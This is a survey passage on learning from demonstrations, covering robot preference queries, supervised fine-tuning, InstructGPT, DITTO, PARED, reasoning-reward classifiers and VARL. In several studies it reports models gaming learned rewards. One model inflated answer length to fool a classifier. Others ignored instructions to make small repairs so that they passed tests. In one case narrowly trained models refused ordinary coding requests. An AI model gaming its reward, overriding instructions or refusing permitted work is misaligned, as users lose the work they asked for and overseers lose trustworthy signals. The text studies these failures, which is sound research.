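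Directing people's attention is a stronger intervention, and it can distort what the robot learns. If the robot says it is unsure about distance from people and asks someone to focus on that, they will always pick the path that stays further away from people. The robot learns that distance matters but not how much extra height or delay it is worth. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one unclear feature, explanations improved performance over the first few questions. Performance then declined because the answers no longer contained any information about the other features. One participant in their study wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance.

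A protocol could therefore name the unclear feature in the first few comparisons, then ask people for their overall judgment of each remaining pair. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention in a similar way, but nobody has tested when to make the change or whether new instructions halfway through would confuse people. Either way, the system should record the wording of each question with its answer, so that the learner can treat a choice to stay further from people differently when the question told the person to think about people than when the choice was unprompted.

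## Written demonstrations for language models

People also demonstrate tasks to language models by writing the answer a model should give. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is an answer that suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new deadline. Training a model on such pairs of prompts and answers is called supervised fine-tuning.

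### Behaviour cloning on text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the terms used for robots, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

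Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 4%. If fine-tuning raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the probability of the whole answer rises to about 34%.

This is behaviour cloning, and it has the same weakness as in robotics. In training, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, fine-tuned a small model on 25,000 stories by Reddit users. The fine-tuned model's stories looked human on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in loops, and a language model judge rated them worse than stories from the same model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, add that long training on a few demonstrations leads to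 overfitting, where the model fits those examples closely but does worse on unfamiliar prompts.

### The protocol behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. OpenAI wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The company used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who wrote answers to prompts. The resulting dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.

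At first, the contractors had to write the prompts too, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions. They invented some tasks, wrote some instructions with several worked examples, and based other prompts on what people on the waiting list wanted to use the model for. Later, most prompts came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT. The researchers took at most 200 from each customer and removed personal details.

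After fine-tuning on the demonstrations, they trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the fine-tuned model's reward score. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the final model's answers to GPT-3's. That figure covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed.

A different comparison shows that the choice of prompts matters. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's answers to those of the model trained only on InstructGPT's demonstrations 30% of the time, and the T0 model's answers 27% of the time. The public collections had a different mix of tasks from the one customers asked for, so the result is better evidence about which situations to demonstrate than about who should write the demonstrations.

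A contractor answers a stranger's request, so the answer presumably reflects the contractor's guess at what the customer wants and what they understand OpenAI to want. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general.

Zeng and colleagues describe the demonstrator as typically a human expert, but sometimes a large, well-trained model. In recent research, Damani and colleagues used stories and bug fixes from people, while several of the studies below used answers from models such as GPT-5.1. Model answers are cheap and consistent, but they are evidence of what the model's developers trained it to do and what instructions it was given, rather than direct evidence of what any user wants.

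### Learning one person's preferences from a few examples

A model trained on thousands of answers by many people learns a general style. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method meant to teach a model one person's style from fewer than ten examples. DITTO assumes that the person's examples are better than anything the model currently writes.

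1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the examples.
2. Have it write several drafts for each of the same prompts.
3. Build comparisons from the examples and drafts. In 70% of them, the person's example beats a current draft. In 20% it beats a draft from an earlier round, and in 10% a later draft beats an earlier one.
4. Train the model on these comparisons and return to the second step.

With seven examples and ten drafts for each, a single round gives 70 comparisons between the person's writing and the model's, without any further work from the person. The fourth step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. It treats the reward of an answer as

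α × log(probability now / probability after step 1)

where α is a constant, and adjusts the model until the preferred texts score higher than the rejected ones.

Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on 20 authors, with seven writing samples from each. GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like the author. They then asked 16 people to choose their own email tasks and write four emails. The participants compared the methods' emails for two other tasks without knowing which method wrote each email. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

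| Method | Emails and blogs (GPT-4 judging) | News articles (GPT-4 judging) | Participants' own emails (participants judging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's own instructions | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

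The last column is unusually good evidence about preferences because the participants chose the tasks, wrote the examples and judged the results, whereas researchers assigned the goal in many of the robot studies. However, the study was small, and many participants were doctoral students who already knew how to write prompts. Their experience makes it more striking that their instructions worked less well than their examples.

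One of the researchers also tested demonstrations against comparisons by writing four examples and then judging 500 pairs of the model's drafts. Training on 500 pairs from the original model did no better than DITTO. Even when the drafts came from a model fine-tuned on the four examples, it took more than 500 pairs to match DITTO. A choice between two drafts teaches little about someone's style if neither draft is close to it. However, the test involved only one person, who had a clear idea of the emails they wanted.

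The gains from more examples shrink quickly. On the emails and blogs, three examples improved the win rate by 12% relative to one example, and seven improved it by 15%. Training on such a narrow task also made some models refuse to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the personal training for unrelated requests prevented this.

DITTO assumes that people prefer their demonstrations to the model's own answers, but this can fail when they write carelessly. Participants in the user study could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they changed nearly half of the text on average. DITTO also counts the sentences they left alone as preferred, although they may have kept some only because they were good enough. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to SPIN, an earlier method that also ranks demonstrations above the model's answers. They point out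 that the ranking isn't always right and that training on it can make a model worse.

### The reward implied by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may already contain a reward function. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is equivalent to a special case of an IRL method called inverse soft-Q learning. For each token,

log P(token) = reward + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

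where V is the value of a situation. The V terms are potential-based shaping, so using the log-probability as a reward leads to the same best policies as using the reward itself.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily reveal why somebody wrote an answer, because any policy, however strange, scores well under a reward equal to its own log-probabilities. If the writers habitually misspell a word, the misspelling earns a high reward. Armstrong and Mindermann made the same argument with a reward that gives a person one point for doing whatever they happen to do.

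The implied reward is still useful for training because it can score answers that nobody wrote. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up would favour short answers. Li, Vu and their co-authors therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token gets +0.69 if its probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 between that copy and the fine-tuned model, and −1.10 if it fell from 0.3 to 0.1. In one illustration, they changed the multiplier in a correct calculation of overtime pay from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. In tests of instruction following, models trained further with this reward consistently did better than models that were only fine-tuned.

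Zhang and colleagues use the model from before fine-tuning as the baseline. This lets them train on extra prompts that have no written answers, which helps when prompts are plentiful but good writers are scarce. For one model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the average score on four kinds of test was 30.0 after fine-tuning and rose to 32.4 with their method.

### PARED: a reward that developers can inspect

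A reward made of token probabilities is hard to interpret. PARED, a method introduced by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead infers a reward from a few named features.

1. Collect demonstrations and the model's own answers to the same prompts.
2. Reduce each answer to eight numbers. Another language model rates its helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Five numbers show how much of the text belongs to each of five topics, which software derives from the words. The last is the length in tokens.
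3. Train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's answers. It forms a weighted sum of the eight numbers, their squares and their products with one another, 44 terms in all, and converts it into a probability D that the answer is a demonstration.
4. Use log D as the reward. An answer with D = 0.8 gets −0.22, and one with D = 0.2 gets −1.61.
5. Use the reward to pick the best of several answers, or to train the model. During training, the software keeps refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from where it started.

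This extends Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature totals. Once each of the 44 terms has the same average in the demonstrations as in the model's answers, the classifier can do no better than chance.

Wiliński and colleagues adapt one language model to different audiences by telling it who is asking and training a separate classifier for each audience. They had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 demonstrations, half following instructions for answering adults and half following stricter instructions for answering children. Given a new demonstration and an answer from the model, the adult classifier ranked the demonstration higher 83% of the time and the child classifier 91%.

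Picking answers with these classifiers helped much less. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and compared the one with the highest reward to another chosen at random. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the highest-reward answer in 54.1% of decided cases for adults, which could be chance, and 62.7% for children (58.2% overall). Recognising GPT-5.1's writing is a different problem from finding the best of 16 answers by the same model, and those answers were often very similar.

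Training worked better. The next table shows how often the judge preferred a trained model with 3 billion parameters to the original, with ties excluded.

| Training on 4,000 demonstrations | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
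| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

Fine-tuning followed by PARED had the highest win rate, although PARED alone did worse overall than fine-tuning alone. Simply maximising the two ratings made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that the classifier learned something from the demonstrations about how to balance them. But this didn't hold for a second model, Gemma 3, which won 61.8% of the time after fine-tuning followed by PARED and 75.9% after fine-tuning followed by maximising the ratings. With only 500 demonstrations, the first model won 57.9% of the time after fine-tuning, 64.6% after PARED alone and 65.5% after both.

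No adult or child wrote or judged any of these answers. The experiment shows that one model can learn two styles from two sets of examples, but not that the audience would want either style.

### Rewards for reasoning and trained critics

Other methods infer rewards for reasoning problems. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a classifier that can score individual tokens of a solution. They warn that labelling all expert solutions as good and all the model's solutions as bad teaches the classifier to recognise style. Their good examples therefore include the model's own solutions that reach the expert's final answer. Their bad examples include the model's other solutions and expert solutions with errors inserted.

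In seven of nine combinations of model and subject, at least one of the method's three versions beat fine-tuning. Results varied widely between versions. On school maths problems, for example, one model got 70.1% right after fine-tuning, 85.8% with a reward based on the final token and 38.4% with a reward for every token. However, rewards for every token helped to find mistakes. With one model, the largest drop in reward came within one token of an inserted error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

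The method depends on problems with a definite final answer. For these problems, checking whether the model agrees with the expert is close to checking whether the model is right, so these results are more about correctness than preference.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the classifier with a critic that reasons in words. One language model acts as both writer and critic. The writer answers a question, and the critic is shown that answer next to the expert's and has to say which is the expert's or declare a tie. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, the writer is rewarded when the critic is wrong, and both get partial credit for a tie. Without ties, a writer as good as the expert would receive random rewards.

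| Method | Test | Fine-tuning alone | With the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARED after fine-tuning | Wins against the original model | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Fanconi and colleagues | School maths, best version | 70.1% | 85.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | Combining four numbers to make 24 | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | General maths | 42.3% | 57.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | Wins against experts' poems | 5.9% | 25.0% |

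The rows come from different models and tests, so readers can't use them to rank the methods. In the number puzzle, much of the gain came from learning to search for longer. When Cai and colleagues limited the reasoning to 256 tokens, their method solved only 33.1% of the puzzles, fewer than fine-tuning did. With 4,096 tokens, it solved 61.3%. The quality of the poems is more a matter of taste, but GPT-5 judged them and was told to consider literary quality and fit to the prompt, so a higher score doesn't show that the model learned what the poets cared about.

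### What the classifier actually learns

A classifier can use any difference between demonstrations and a model's answers, even one the writer didn't care about. Length is the best-documented example. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting their classifier, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier had learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations. Its weights for adults imply that this growth alone multiplies the odds of "demonstration" by about ten, ignoring how length interacts with the other features. By the end, it ranked the model's answers above the real demonstrations about 92% of the time.

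Refitting kept the average length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. Leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well after fine-tuning (84.6%), and far better for PARED alone (84.6% instead of 72.1%). The developers could find the fault because length was one of eight named features. With a neural network that takes the whole text as input, they would have had to notice the fault by reading the answers.

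Damani and colleagues had this problem with their stories. Their method, VARL, combines a classifier with a check that an answer succeeds:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

A story "passed" if a language model chose it over one written by a human. A classifier that read the full text relied heavily on length, so story length swung back and forth during training. Giving the classifier short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and the stories better.

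VARL also shows what demonstrations can add to a check. Without the classifier, training on the story judge's verdicts produced an ominous tone in more than half the stories, compared with 10% of human ones. In program repair, models trained only to pass tests rewrote the code from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65% while keeping the changes about as small as people's. Users may well want small changes, but the human repairs came from programming competitions, where people may also change little because they are in a hurry. The classifier can't distinguish haste from a preference for small changes.

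The habits of a few writers can have an outsized effect too. Suppose 40 people write equal numbers of answers and one of them opens every answer with an apology, so that 2.5% of the demonstrations do. The model currently apologises in 0.1% of its answers. In Damani and colleagues' analysis, the best possible classifier gives

D = share of demonstrations / (share of demonstrations + share of the model's answers)

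For answers that open with an apology, D is 0.025 / 0.026, or 96%. If nobody refits the classifier, the model can get a higher reward by apologising every time, although 39 of the 40 writers never do. With refitting, D falls to one half once the model apologises in 2.5% of its answers. The model then reproduces the mixture of writers, much as plain fine-tuning would, but its apologies still aren't matched to the users who want them.

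### How much the choice of writers matters

Shaikh and colleagues trained their 20 personal models from the same starting model, each on seven texts by a different author. GPT-4 usually rated DITTO's writing as closer to the author's than the other methods' writing, so a few pages by one writer are enough to change a model's style noticeably. PARED, which used two audiences, shows that the instructions given to a writer also matter, at least when the writer is GPT-5.1.

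Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. This suggests that the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of its demonstrators. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people could agree that InstructGPT was better while disagreeing about what a good answer would be. The researchers say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree.

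A more demanding test would have two groups write answers to the same contested prompts. Researchers would then train one model on each group's answers and ask both groups to judge the models' outputs without knowing which model wrote which. If each group prefers its own model, the demonstrations have conveyed something the groups disagree about. The instructions and typical answer length should also be the same for both groups, since otherwise people might just be choosing the longer answer.
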